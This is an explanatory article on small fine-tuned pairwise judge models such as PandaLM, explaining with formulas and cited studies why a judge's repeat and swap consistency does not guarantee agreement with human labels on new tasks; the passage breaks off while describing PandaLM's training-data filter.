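# Why small fine-tuned judge models can be consistent and still misjudge tasks they were not trained for

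## What a pairwise judge model is and how it is tested

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the output of other language models. A pairwise judge takes an instruction and two answers to it, and outputs which answer is better or that they tie. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, compare versions of a model, and produce preference data for training. Some judges are large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that are given a written prompt. Others are much smaller models that researchers have trained further only to judge. PandaLM-7B, an early example that Wang, Yu and colleagues presented in *PandaLM* (2023), has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A small judge like this can give very stable verdicts and still disagree with the people whose standards matter in a new task.

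### Why developers use models to judge models

People are the obvious judges of whether an answer is good, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". A developer who tries twenty versions of a model needs twenty rounds of rating. Older automatic metrics are fast but crude. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. This works tolerably for translation, where good versions tend to resemble each other, but it fails for a request such as "write a travel post about Hawaii", because two excellent posts may share few phrases. A language model can apply a standard written in plain words and give a reason for its verdict.

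The easiest way to get such a judge is to send each pair of answers to a large commercial model over the internet. Developers have three complaints about this.

The first is cost. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, write the bill for N judgments as

C = N · (αB_in + βB)

where B_in is the length of the prompt, B is the length allowed for the reply, and α and β are the prices per token (a word or piece of a word) read and written. The bill grows in step with N, and a training loop that needs a verdict at every step makes N very large. For ordinary testing, though, this complaint has lost much of its force. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list prices between $0.25 and $4.16 per thousand judgments for a range of current judges, and some small commercial models sit near the bottom of that range.

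Privacy and reproducibility are now the stronger reasons to run a judge model locally. Text sent to an outside provider leaves the local network, which a hospital comparing answers to patients' questions may be unable to allow. The provider can also change the model without notice or withdraw it. Lushtaku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring even though several widely used benchmarks use it as a judge. Once it is gone, nobody can rerun those evaluations. Developers who store a model's weights themselves can keep using the same version.

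These are reasons to run a judge locally, but not to train one, since a developer could download an open general-purpose model and prompt it. Wang and colleagues argued in 2023 that the open models of the time were hard to use as evaluators straight away because they were not designed for assessment. Their remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task.

### Making a judge in three steps

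*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process for building a judge model as data collection, prompt design and fine-tuning.

To collect data, developers take a public set of instructions, have several language models answer each one, and pair up the answers. Human annotators or a larger model such as GPT-4 then choose the better answer in each pair. The larger model is much cheaper, and many developers use one. Whoever chooses the better answers also sets the criterion, the standard by which one answer counts as better. If the annotators prefer tidy prose, the data will favour it, even if nobody wrote that preference down.

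The prompt is a fixed template with slots for the instruction and the two answers, followed by a request for a verdict. PandaLM outputs a verdict of "1", "2" or "Tie", along with a short reason and a reference answer (a trusted or model-written answer to the same instruction). Other templates state a criterion or give the judge a reference answer before it chooses.

In the last step the developers take a base model, usually an open one that already handles general text, and train it on the filled-in templates. The method is ordinary next-token prediction. Write x for the filled template and y for the recorded output, token by token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

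loss = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

which is to say, to raise the probability that the model assigns to each token of the recorded output, given the template and the tokens before it. Suppose the recorded verdict is "2" and the untrained model gives that token a probability of 0.3. The loss on the token is 1.20 (using natural logarithms). Once training has pushed the probability up to 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

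The loss falls when the model reproduces the recorded verdicts, and this formula has no term for clarity, accuracy or safety. The model can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that predicts those verdicts. That feature may be the quality the annotators had in mind or something that tends to go along with it, such as length.

### Choosing between two answers and scoring one

Pairwise choice is one of several ways to set up a judge. In single-answer, or pointwise, grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also describes listwise evaluation, in which the judge ranks a set of answers at once.

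Comparing n models in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 match-ups, so ten models need 45 and fifty need 1,225. Single-answer grading avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise choice suits close cases better and resembles the way people often decide, since saying which of two summaries reads better is easier than deciding whether one deserves a 7.

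Scores convert into choices easily enough on paper. Lushtaku and colleagues turn two scores between 0 and 10 into a probability that answer B beats answer A:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A)))

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points for B gives about 0.65. But a choice computed from two scores may not match the choice the same judge makes when it compares the answers directly. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer 5 and the other 4, then fail to prefer the higher-scoring one in a direct comparison. A result for one format therefore needs to be checked before it is applied to the other.

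Either format can include a reference answer, which helps most when there is a right answer to compare against, as in mathematics. Without a reference, the judge relies only on the knowledge in its own parameters. Li and colleagues write that reference-free evaluation is weak in fields where the model lacks that knowledge.

### Consistency and target alignment

An invented example helps distinguish the measures. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore knee and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. In three clear sentences, answer A says yes, gives a dose, and reminds the patient to take it with food. Answer B rambles, but partway through it warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and it tells the patient to see a pharmacist before taking anything. A judge model that rates answers for clarity picks A, but a doctor checking for safety picks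 B.

**Repeat consistency** is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. If the judge sees the warfarin pair ten times, always with A listed first, and picks A every time, it is perfectly consistent on that item. Verdicts can vary because a language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token, but Yagubyan (2026) points out in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that batching and floating-point rounding on a provider's machines may still change the output.

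With many repeats one can be more exact. Yagubyan defines a flip rate for each item as

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

where N is the number of trials and the n's count the verdicts of each kind. Eight votes for A, one for B and one tie give a flip rate of 0.2. The test has one practical trap: a system that stores earlier replies will hand back the old verdict and make the judge look steadier than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switch such caching off and run each item three to five times.

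A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first has perfect repeat consistency, as Norman and colleagues observe, but its verdicts are worthless. Swapping the answers exposes this fault. **Swap consistency** is the share of pairs on which a judge prefers the same answer after the two answers change places. If answer A moves from first to second place, a judge that really prefers A has to change its output from "1" to "2". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this measure "position consistency", while Norman and colleagues report its opposite, the position flip rate. Some developers use both orders to decide the verdict. Under the cautious rule that Zheng and colleagues adopt, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any conflict counts as a tie.

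Both numbers depend heavily on the pairs in the test. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into a ranking. Each answer i has a hidden strength θ_i, and the probability that it beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

If the two answers are equally strong, the probability is one half, and a reversed verdict is unsurprising. If one is much stronger, a reversal is strong evidence of an error. A low consistency score may therefore be only weak evidence of a poor judge when most pairs in the test are nearly equal, and a high score is easy to get when most pairs have a much stronger answer.

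Inherent consistency means repeat and swap consistency together, since both compare a judge only with itself. **Target alignment** is the degree to which a judge's verdicts agree with trusted labels for the task at hand. The term is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) makes much the same distinction between "self-consistency" and "human alignment".

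On the warfarin pair, the clarity judge can have perfect repeat and swap consistency and zero agreement with the doctor. If a copy editor labeled the pair for clarity instead, the same verdict would be correct. Target alignment is a judge's agreement with a particular set of labels, so interpreting it requires knowing who wrote the labels and what standard they applied.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

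The simplest measure of target alignment is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Many papers call it accuracy or exact match. Not all papers compute it the same way. Norman and colleagues leave out pairs that the human rater called a tie, so their figures are not comparable with figures that include those pairs.

A larger problem with percent agreement is that a judge and a person can agree by luck. Suppose a clinic compares an old chatbot with a new one on 100 patient questions. For each question, a doctor and the judge each choose the better answer, with no ties allowed.

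| | Judge picks new | Judge picks old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor picks new | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Doctor picks old | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 2 = 84 pairs, which sounds respectable. But both of them pick the new chatbot nine times in ten, so they would agree often even if the judge ignored the answers and chose at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

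κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.84, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products gives p_e: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. It can be negative even when raw agreement is high, as in one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

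Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is too harsh in such cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example from medicine, in which three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether each had randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and the evaluators' agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. The paper recommends another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the clinic's table, AC1 estimates chance agreement at 0.18, compared with 0.82 for kappa, which gives an AC1 of 0.80.

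The same hundred verdicts therefore give a kappa of 0.11 and an AC1 of 0.80, and both figures are correct. AC1 is high because the doctor and the judge rarely disagree, while kappa is low because the judge's verdicts are little help in finding the ten questions on which the doctor went against the usual choice. The judge found two of them. If the new chatbot gave dangerous advice on those ten questions, kappa is more useful to the clinic.

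*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) replaces kappa with a similar statistic, Scott's pi, because of a separate objection. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, so it does not fully penalise a judge for favouring one category more than the human does. That difference is part of what a test should measure. Scott's pi pools the two raters' category frequencies before calculating chance agreement. In the clinic's table both raters have the same totals, so the two statistics are equal.

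Developers can check repeat and swap consistency without paying for labels, but checking target alignment requires fresh labels for every new task. Huang and colleagues observe that developers have mostly tested fine-tuned judges on in-domain tests, which they build in the same way as the training data. Zheng and colleagues cautioned early on that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". A judge can give the same verdict on every repeat and after every swap and still fail to match the people whose task it is. In the warfarin pair, there are at least two possible explanations, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The judge may have learned to reward clarity and kept doing so when safety was what mattered, or it may not know that ibuprofen and warfarin are a dangerous combination.

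## What a judge's consistency can and cannot show

Developers would save a lot of money on labels if they could measure a judge's consistency instead of its target alignment. Simple arithmetic shows how far consistency can substitute for target alignment.

### How swap consistency limits accuracy

Suppose trusted labels identify the better answer in every pair of a test set, and the judge sees each pair in both orders and never outputs a tie. Let c be its swap consistency, and q the share of the consistent pairs on which its choice matches the label.

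On a consistent pair, the judge's two verdicts are both right or both wrong. On any other pair it prefers A in one order and B in the other, so exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Averaged over both orders,

accuracy = c·q + (1 − c)/2

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1,

(1 − c)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + c)/2

A judge with consistency c = 0.5 has an accuracy between 0.25 and 0.75. With c = 0.9 the range is 0.05 to 0.95, and with c = 1 it is 0 to 1. Low consistency therefore rules out high accuracy, but a highly consistent judge can have almost any accuracy. If the judge may also output ties, the upper limit still holds, because two different verdicts cannot both match one label. The lower limit drops to zero, because both verdicts can be wrong.

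Two hypothetical judges each evaluate 1,000 pairs. Judge X sticks to its choice on 950 pairs (c = 0.95) and is right on 494 of them (q = 0.52). Counting half of the other 50 as right gives it an accuracy of 0.519, barely better than a coin toss. Judge Y sticks to its choice on only 700 pairs (c = 0.70) but is right on 630 of them (q = 0.90). Counting half of the other 300 as right gives it an accuracy of 0.78. A developer who compared the two on consistency alone would pick X, the less accurate judge.

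A judge can reach c = 1 without any understanding. If it always picks the longer answer, it makes the same choice in either order and on every repeat, unless the lengths are equal. Its accuracy is then the share of pairs in which the longer answer has the better label. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share is 40.3% on RewardBench, a public set of labelled answer pairs, so the rule does worse there than guessing.

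The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

accuracy = 1/2 + c·(q − 1/2)

Here q − 1/2 is the judge's advantage over guessing on the pairs where it has a stable preference, and c scales that advantage. More consistency therefore raises accuracy if q is above one half and lowers it if q is below one half. The consistency test measures only c, and measuring q requires labels.

### The reliability ceiling

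Psychologists have long had a similar limit for scores. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true part T and a random error E, and the reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from the true part, r = Var(T)/Var(X). Let X be a judge's scores and Y the scores that people give to the same answers. If the errors are unrelated to the true parts and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, and

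corr(X, Y) = corr(T_X, T_Y) · √(r_X · r_Y) ≤ √(r_X · r_Y)

The inequality follows because no correlation can exceed 1. The left side is the judge's validity, meaning its correlation with human scores. If the judge's reliability is 0.81 and the human scores have a reliability of 0.64, the judge's validity cannot exceed √0.81 × √0.64 = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When both reliabilities are 1, the limit is also 1, and the judge's validity can still be anywhere below it.

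The assumption that errors are random fits language models poorly, because their errors tend to repeat. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on each pair of answers and took the majority vote. They used LLMBar, a test set that pairs a correct answer with one that may look better on the surface. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the errors of separate votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Averaging removes random error, but little of these judges' error was random, so going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, only from 0.463 to 0.482.

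In the theory, an error that a judge repeats every time is part of its true score, so it raises reliability. If the judge and a group of people both overrate long answers, their errors are not independent, and the observed correlation between their scores can exceed the supposed ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. The same judge can have different reliabilities for identical repeats, swapped answers and reworded prompts. Identical repeats usually give the highest ceiling, because that test changes the input least.

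### Steady scores and weak agreement with people

Tiwari measured how far two small general-purpose models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fall below such a ceiling. Each model scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times, using the same written rubric. Nine people also scored the answers. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation between each model's scores and the average human score (1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 for none) was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

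Disagreement among the human raters does not explain this. Their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the reliability of their combined score was 0.996. Even if a judge's reliability were as low as 0.9, its correlation with that combined score could still reach √(0.9 × 0.996), or about 0.95.

LLaMA's scores were more consistent than Qwen's when repeated, but further from the human scores. LLaMA scored answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. Agreement with people also varied by subject: LLaMA's correlations with human scores were 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics, while Qwen's were 0.678 and 0.506.

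These judges scored answers one at a time, and a judge that adds 23 points to every score can still choose the better of two answers. All 300 answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half were no longer than 77 characters. The correlations might well be higher for a more typical set of answers.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, changed repeat consistency directly. They asked three open models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, ran each judge three times, and measured repeat consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings. They then turned off random sampling so that each judge would always return the same label for a given summary.

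| Judge | Alpha across sampled runs | Accuracy, one sampled run | Accuracy, sampling off | Accuracy, majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Accuracy here is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. The more repeatable judges in the table are also more accurate, but when a judge is made perfectly repeatable, its accuracy falls slightly, though by no more than the normal variation between runs. A reader who saw only the first two columns of numbers might have expected a large improvement. The majority vote did help these judges, so some of their errors were random, unlike most of the errors that Yang and colleagues found in the Qwen3 family.

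*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 with several open models of about seven billion parameters. On factuality, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with GPT-4's about as well as Mistral-Instruct's did (0.54 and 0.56), but GPT-3.5 was much less consistent with itself. GPT-4's scores are a weak substitute for human labels, so this result only suggests that one judge can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

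### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In the largest comparison, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 pairwise verdicts from 21 general-purpose models, all at temperature 0. They used three sets of labelled pairs. MT-Bench has human preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has labels for objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. They also ran repeat and swap tests on 17 of the models, using MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

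Five of those judges, with their results on JudgeBench, show how the measures can separate. Repeat reliability is again Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Repeat reliability | Pairs reversed by a swap | Kappa with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25.3% | 0.283 |
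| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 0.596 |

The top three judges are almost equally repeatable, but the kappa of Claude Opus 4.6 is three times that of Qwen 3 8B. The swap test reveals Qwen's strong bias toward one position. On MT-Bench, the answer in that position won about 69% of the time.

Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-5 are harder to tell apart without labels. A swap reverses about a quarter of their verdicts. Llama is more repeatable, but GLM-5 has twice the kappa.

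Norman and colleagues' published figures for all seventeen judges give a correlation of 0.32 between repeat reliability and kappa on JudgeBench, and 0.89 between swap consistency and kappa. With so few judges, the true correlation for repeat reliability could easily be zero. The correlation for swap consistency is high, which is a good reason for developers to spend their time on swaps instead of repeats.

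Part of that second correlation follows from the accuracy formula itself. If every judge had the same q above one half, accuracy would rise in a straight line with c and the correlation would be perfect. But q varied. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of the JudgeBench labels and Qwen 3 8B matched 64.5%. Putting those figures and the reversal rates into the formula gives a q of roughly 0.97 for Claude and 0.73 for Qwen. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figures come from a separate run in which each judge saw each pair once. If Qwen kept its q and became as consistent as Claude, its accuracy would rise to about 72%, which closes only a quarter of the gap between them. The rest of the gap comes from Qwen being wrong more often on the pairs where its preference is stable.

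### Consistency when the prompt changes

Repeats and swaps leave the wording of the prompt alone. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven general-purpose judges four versions of each scoring prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. They analysed the scores with a method from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Here it separates the quality of an item from the effect of the prompt. Each item j has a hidden quality θ_j, and under prompt version p the probability that it scores at least k is

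P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

where α_p measures how sharply the scores respond to quality and β_pk is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not.

Choi and colleagues computed two measures of consistency from the fitted model. The first, C_V, measures how much the spread of θ among items with the same score varies, in relative terms, between prompt versions. They accept values up to about 0.1. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They require at least 0.7. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion.

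Judges that rated generated images had the highest marginal reliability, at 0.80 to 0.96, but their item-by-item correlation with human ratings was close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for text. A developer who looked only at marginal reliability would have trusted these judges most. They also failed the other test badly, with C_V between 0.16 and 1.32, so small changes of wording did expose a problem.

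On text tasks, a judge can pass both tests and still match people poorly. When GPT-4o rated whether summaries were faithful to their sources, it had a C_V of 0.05 and a marginal reliability of 0.91, but the distance between its distribution of hidden quality and the human one was 0.55, among the largest in the study. GPT-4o-mini failed both tests when it rated the coherence of chatbot answers, at 0.40 and 0.54, yet its distance from the human distribution was only 0.15, the joint smallest. These results are weaker evidence than the near-zero correlations for images, because the tasks differ and two distributions can match even when a judge and a person disagree about individual answers.

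### Verdicts that stay the same when they should change

A judge does well on all these tests by keeping its verdict. But a judge of medical safety should also change its verdict when someone deletes the warning about bleeding from the rambling answer in the warfarin example. A judge that rates clarity may not, since the answer is now shorter and just as readable.

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of behaviour:

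S = the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the judged property alone

R = the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that alters the property

They also proved that neither number limits the other. They constructed a judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after harmless edits and changes it with probability r after meaningful ones. Because s and r apply to different edits, they can take any values. The proof shows that such a judge is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how real judges behave.

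The property in the experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A model made small edits to claims, such as widening "some" to "all" or removing a hedge like "may". Three people then decided whether each edited claim said more than the original, without knowing which was which. This check reduced 478 items to 246 edits that changed the property as intended and 96 that left it unchanged. Seven judges from seven companies graded the claims, and Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for each judge so that S was at least 0.90.

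On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits (S) but responded to only 31.9% of meaningful ones (R). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 56.1%. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of harmless edits but responded to only 9.3% of meaningful ones. The judges responded to 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers and only 21.0% of removed hedges, although human annotators recognised both reliably.

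Judges' consistency across repeated grading did not predict their sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, had by far the lowest agreement with its own earlier grades, at 0.41, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had perfect agreement with itself and an R of 0.408. Random variation does not explain Haiku's lead, since only about 8% of harmless edits changed its verdict.

The seven judges are mostly small, inexpensive models, and overclaiming in science is a subtle property. A judge might also detect a change that its grades are too coarse to show. Chen and colleagues also dropped the two types of harmless edit that added length, because the annotators could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim. S therefore does not cover padding, one of the edits most likely to sway a judge. Even so, a judge with an R of 0.093 responds to very little of what people see in these claims.

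### The case for consistency as a proxy

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about consistency. Their test suite, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which makes 19,500 judgments. A full run costs less than $7, and they estimate that the same number of human judgments would cost about $82,000.

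Sage produces two scores. The first is the share of pairs on which a judge fails the swap test. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's choices to form a coherent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, whatever order the labels rank the three answers in. The second score is therefore a lower limit on the number of errors.

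Feng and colleagues compared these scores with error rates on labelled benchmarks across thirteen general-purpose models. They used Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the models. Failures on the swap test correlated at 0.890 with errors on RewardBench 2 and at 0.802 with errors on LLMBar. The correlations for the ranking score were almost as high, at 0.879 and 0.791.

These correlations are strong, and other researchers have found similar ones. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy on LLMBar and the share of verdicts that a swap reverses, though their eight judges come from only two model families and so are fewer than eight independent cases. The JudgeBench figure of 0.89 from Norman and colleagues' data agrees with this result. Among general-purpose models, those that pass more swap tests are usually better judges.

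Feng and colleagues also reasonably criticize human labels. When they had different annotators judge the two orders of each pair, the answers conflicted on 14.5% of pairs in an easier set and 33.2% in a harder one. These figures mix disagreement between people with the effect of order, so they are not directly comparable to a model's swap consistency. But they show that labels can be noisy, and noisy labels make every judge look worse than it is. The remedy is better labels or several annotators for each pair, because a consistency score doesn't measure what people want.

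A perfectly consistent judge can still make any number of errors. A judge that ranks six answers by length has a coherent ranking, passes every swap test, and gets the best possible score on Sage, but this shows only that its minimum number of errors is zero. Sage is more useful for rejecting judges, because inconsistent verdicts guarantee some errors. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2%. By the upper limit derived earlier, its accuracy on the 1,120 pairs cannot exceed 62% whatever the labels are, so it can be ruled out without paying for labels.

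### From general judges to one specialised judge

For several reasons, a developer can't safely infer from these correlations that a consistent small fine-tuned judge is probably accurate on a new task.

The Sage correlation comes from thirteen models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more capable model is likely to be better at both recognising the same answer in a new position and spotting a mistake, so general ability could produce the correlation without consistency causing accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment fits this explanation, since the more consistent judges were also more accurate, but forcing judges to be consistent did not improve their accuracy.

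Fine-tuning can also change a judge's consistency without changing its general ability. Feng and colleagues tested six fine-tuned judges on the harder part of Sage, and five were more consistent than their base models. M-Prometheus-7B, for example, failed the swap test on 52.8% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for its base model. They take this as evidence that fine-tuned judges usually make better judgments. They may be right for tasks that resemble the training data, but the correlation with accuracy covers only the thirteen general models. Training that gives a judge a firm rule will raise c whether or not the rule suits a new task.

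A new criterion changes the labels, and therefore q, but it can leave c unchanged. In the worked example, judge Y has c = 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.78. If a second group of people applied a criterion that reversed every label, the same verdicts would have an accuracy of 0.22, but the swap consistency would still be 0.70. Real criteria overlap more than this because, for example, a clear answer is often also a safe one. A developer would also put the new criterion in the prompt, which might change the verdicts, but a consistency score can't show whether the change made them more accurate.

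The data from Norman and colleagues allow a rough test of whether a judge's consistency on one benchmark predicts its accuracy on another. Across seventeen judges, the correlation between consistency under the swap test and agreement with the labels is 0.89 when both are measured on JudgeBench. It falls to 0.54, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.8, when the swap test comes from MT-Bench and the labels still come from JudgeBench. Consistency on human preferences is thus a much weaker guide to accuracy on objective correctness. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where a swap reversed only 7.7% of its verdicts, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

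This comparison still involves broadly trained models and two general benchmarks. The gap could be larger for a small judge trained on one criterion and tested on another. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with no special training as a judge, had an accuracy of 0.779 on PandaLM's test set and 0.463 on LLMBar. The second figure is slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, though its margin of error includes 0.5. If q was below 0.5 on the LLMBar pairs, making this judge more consistent would have made it less accurate on them.

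The benchmarks used to compute the correlations may also favour judges that rely on surface features. Chen and colleagues trained predictors that use only such features, including length and punctuation, and the predictors matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench 2. A judge with a stable preference for the right surface features would be consistent and score above chance on that benchmark. On a task where those features are unrelated to the correct answer, it would still be consistent but do no better than guessing.

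Feng and colleagues attribute much of judges' inconsistency to "situational preference", in which a judge applies different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had a model write one rubric for each question and keep to it, failures on the swap test fell by 16.1%. This makes it even riskier to infer accuracy from consistency, because a fixed standard can make a judge more consistent even when the standard is wrong. A fine-tuned judge that always rewards clarity would have little situational preference and so would be consistent, but rewarding clarity is also why it picks the dangerous answer in the warfarin example.

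When a specialised judge does well on a swap test, it is useful to estimate q on the new task next, which does not always take many labels. With labels for 100 randomly chosen consistent pairs, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.05 for judge X (q = 0.52) and 0.03 for judge Y (q = 0.90). These errors are small enough to tell the two judges apart easily, provided that the labellers apply the criterion the task requires.

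## How PandaLM was trained and what its authors tested

PandaLM is a good case for separating consistency from accuracy because Wang and colleagues published its training recipe, its human test set and enough raw counts to calculate some figures they did not report. It first appeared in 2023 and was presented at a conference in 2024, so it is old for the field.

Wang and colleagues built PandaLM for a narrow job. They wanted a cheap judge that could tell which fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, gave the better chatbot. They tried 80 combinations of settings for each of five models and had PandaLM-7B pick the best. PandaLM worked for that job. On 170 instructions, human evaluators preferred the models trained with PandaLM's settings on 80 and those trained with the standard settings on 25, on average, and called the rest ties.

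### Learning from GPT-3.5

The instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 that a GPT-3.5 model had written. Wang and colleagues took five open models of about seven billion parameters (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia), fine-tuned them the same way and collected their answers. They then gave pairs of answers to GPT-3.5, which chose the better one or declared a tie, briefly explained why, and wrote its own reference answer.

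In one published training example, the instruction is to give an example of qualitative data. The first answer is customer feedback and the second is a customer review. GPT-3.5 labels the pair a tie, with the explanation that both are correct, and gives an interview transcript as its reference answer.

The prompts for GPT-3.5 listed criteria to consider (correctness, relative conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality and adherence to instructions) and faults to look for (faulty logic, repetition, bad grammar and irrelevant material). PandaLM's prompt contains neither list, so the model had to learn the criteria from GPT-3.5's verdicts and reasons. The template also has no slot where a user can name a different criterion.

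Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticized this kind of training in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, objecting that some existing judges had been trained only on synthetic data such as Alpaca, with no criteria for particular kinds of task. For their own judge, Auto-J, they wrote 332 criteria covering 58 kinds of request and gave GPT-4 the relevant ones when it produced the training verdicts. But they left the criteria out of Auto-J's prompt too, because early versions given them often just paraphrased them. PandaLM's fixed prompt was therefore not simply an oversight.

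GPT-3.5 produced all the verdicts used to train PandaLM, and people labelled only the test data. Wang and colleagues concede that these GPT-3.5 verdicts "may not fully resonate with human preferences". Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, mistakenly describe PandaLM as trained on human preferences collected from a crowd.

Wang and colleagues trained PandaLM with ordinary next-token prediction on 300,000 examples, making two passes through the data and cutting inputs off at 1,024 tokens. They also trained a larger version, PandaLM-70B, from LLaMA 2.

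### Three choices that favour stable verdicts

GPT-3.5's verdict often changed when the two answers were swapped. Wang and colleagues therefore collected its verdicts in both orders and dropped every example on which the two conflicted, leaving 300,000 examples.

This filter improves the labels. If the teacher had the same figures as judge Y in the previous section, with a swap consistency of 0.70 and the right answer on 90% of its consistent pairs, the filter would keep 700 of 1,000 pairs, and 630 of those would have the right label. Label accuracy would rise from 78% to 90%. But the remaining 70 labels would be mistakes that the teacher makes in both orders. If GPT-3.5 chose the clear but dangerous answer to the warfarin question in both orders, the example would pass the filter and PandaLM would learn from it. The filter also tends to discard close calls, so PandaLM trains mostly on pairs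 that its teacher found easy to separate.

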